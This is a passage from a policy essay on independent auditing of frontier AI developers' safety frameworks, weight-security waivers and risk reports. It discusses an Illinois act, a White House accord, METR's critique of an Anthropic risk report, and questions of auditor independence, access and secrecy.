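The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to providing an outside check on individual waivers. From January 1, 2028, large frontier developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights. They must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

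If the framework requires two people to approve access to weights, the cluster's waiver is a departure from it, and the auditor has to describe and explain that departure if it is material. The waiver record should already contain much of the explanation.

But the auditor measures a developer against the developer's own framework, so a developer that promises only "layered controls", or that gives itself a generous waiver process, may have nothing to report. The Act also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a dangerous model trained with fewer falls outside the audit. It requires "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any. Depending on the standard, an auditor might try to break into the cluster or only read its paperwork.

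#### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord. They have agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

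Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord calls for outsiders to assess whether controls work, which goes further than checking procedure. Desai complains that the Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to make these assessments, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The complaint is reasonable, even though Desai runs an audit firm that sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules.

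Desai and Stan give second-hand accounts of the Accord, and neither mentions waivers or the security of weights. By their description, an auditor could examine the cluster's waiver, but nothing guarantees this. The companies are choosing their auditors now, and each could settle this by adding one sentence to the contract to give the auditor the full register.

### METR rejects the evidence for a judgement

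Outsiders have already challenged a developer's published risk judgement. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. The evaluator METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%.

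Five employees at first gave a higher answer, but after following up with them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. From Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. An auditor of waivers should likewise report weak evidence without calling the claim false, because the cluster may be as safe as the CEO believes even if the record doesn't prove it.

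METR published two versions of its review. The second left out the complaint about the miscounted answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct it. But METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original, which shows the report as METR received it. Auditors should likewise keep a finding in their report after the developer fixes the problem.

METR's review doesn't assess whether anyone could steal Anthropic's weights. METR examined only the section on automated research, not the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and didn't discuss security. It also didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to keep some of the evidence private. METR's review of the August report also concerned automated research, but Anthropic put at least one subsection on weight security in a different chapter, the one on misaligned models.

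### Who could do this work now

Probably no single kind of organisation has all the skills needed. METR knows a lot about what models can do, but says in its review that it lacks relevant expertise in cybersecurity. Audit firms such as Schellman know how to check registers, choose samples and interview executives, but their staff may not be able to break into a research cluster. Security testing firms can do that, but may have little practice judging whether a CEO made an informed decision.

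A developer could hire a joint team now, with an audit firm in charge, security testers to attack the compensating controls, and a model evaluator to judge what a thief could do with each model. Desai also thinks audits of AI need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals. The American accountants' institute AICPA and the certification company AIUC are offering a new service that combines a standard audit of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The service isn't designed for weight security, but quarterly tests would suit waivers that last 90 days.

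The auditors who already certify developers under ISO 27001 could also help check waivers, if the developers extend their certificates to cover their research clusters.

### Independence, access and secrecy

The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois prohibits the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits the developer from tying payment to the audit's result. But the auditor still hopes to be hired again the next year. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, and the Trust must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. A developer could go further by letting an independent board committee hire the auditor for a fixed three-year term that management couldn't cut short.

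Careless audit firms can also undercut careful ones on price, as another auditor warns in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). A minimum list of audit steps, including a test of every serious waiver, would make the cheapest bids easier to compare with the rest. Under the Accord's timetable, companies have to hire their auditors a month before their internal standards are due, and may be tempted to ask them to help write those standards. An auditor who helped would later be checking their own work.

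An outside auditor's access depends on what the developer agrees to provide. During an earlier review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, but METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations with five employees. Summaries wouldn't be enough for an auditor who has to find out what a CEO understood. The auditor needs to speak to the CEO directly, and to collect system settings rather than have staff select them.

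*Embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could help check waivers. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some, and he wants the law to require them. How much they could help depends on which employees' access they get. Most staff at a careful company can't see the risk register or the settings on the machines that hold its weights. At Anthropic, an evaluator with ordinary clearance might not see the fully unredacted Risk Report.

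The auditor's files are a security problem too, because the full register and the red-team reports together would show a thief where to attack. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' notes and copies and require them to work on the premises. Some restrictions are sensible, but no auditor can compare 40 waivers with the settings on hundreds of machines without taking notes. The auditor could keep the notes on a computer that never leaves the building and lock it in a safe that the developer can't open alone. A later auditor could then check the work.

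Secrecy can also let a developer control what gets published. METR's review took about nine weeks from official start to publication, and Anthropic could veto publication throughout. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Under its current policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to comment within 30 days and lets them publish whatever isn't confidential. For waivers, the contract should let the auditor publish the type of opinion (clean, qualified, adverse or none) without the developer's consent. A thief would learn very little from an adverse opinion about where to look, and customers need to know about it before they rely on the developer's claim.
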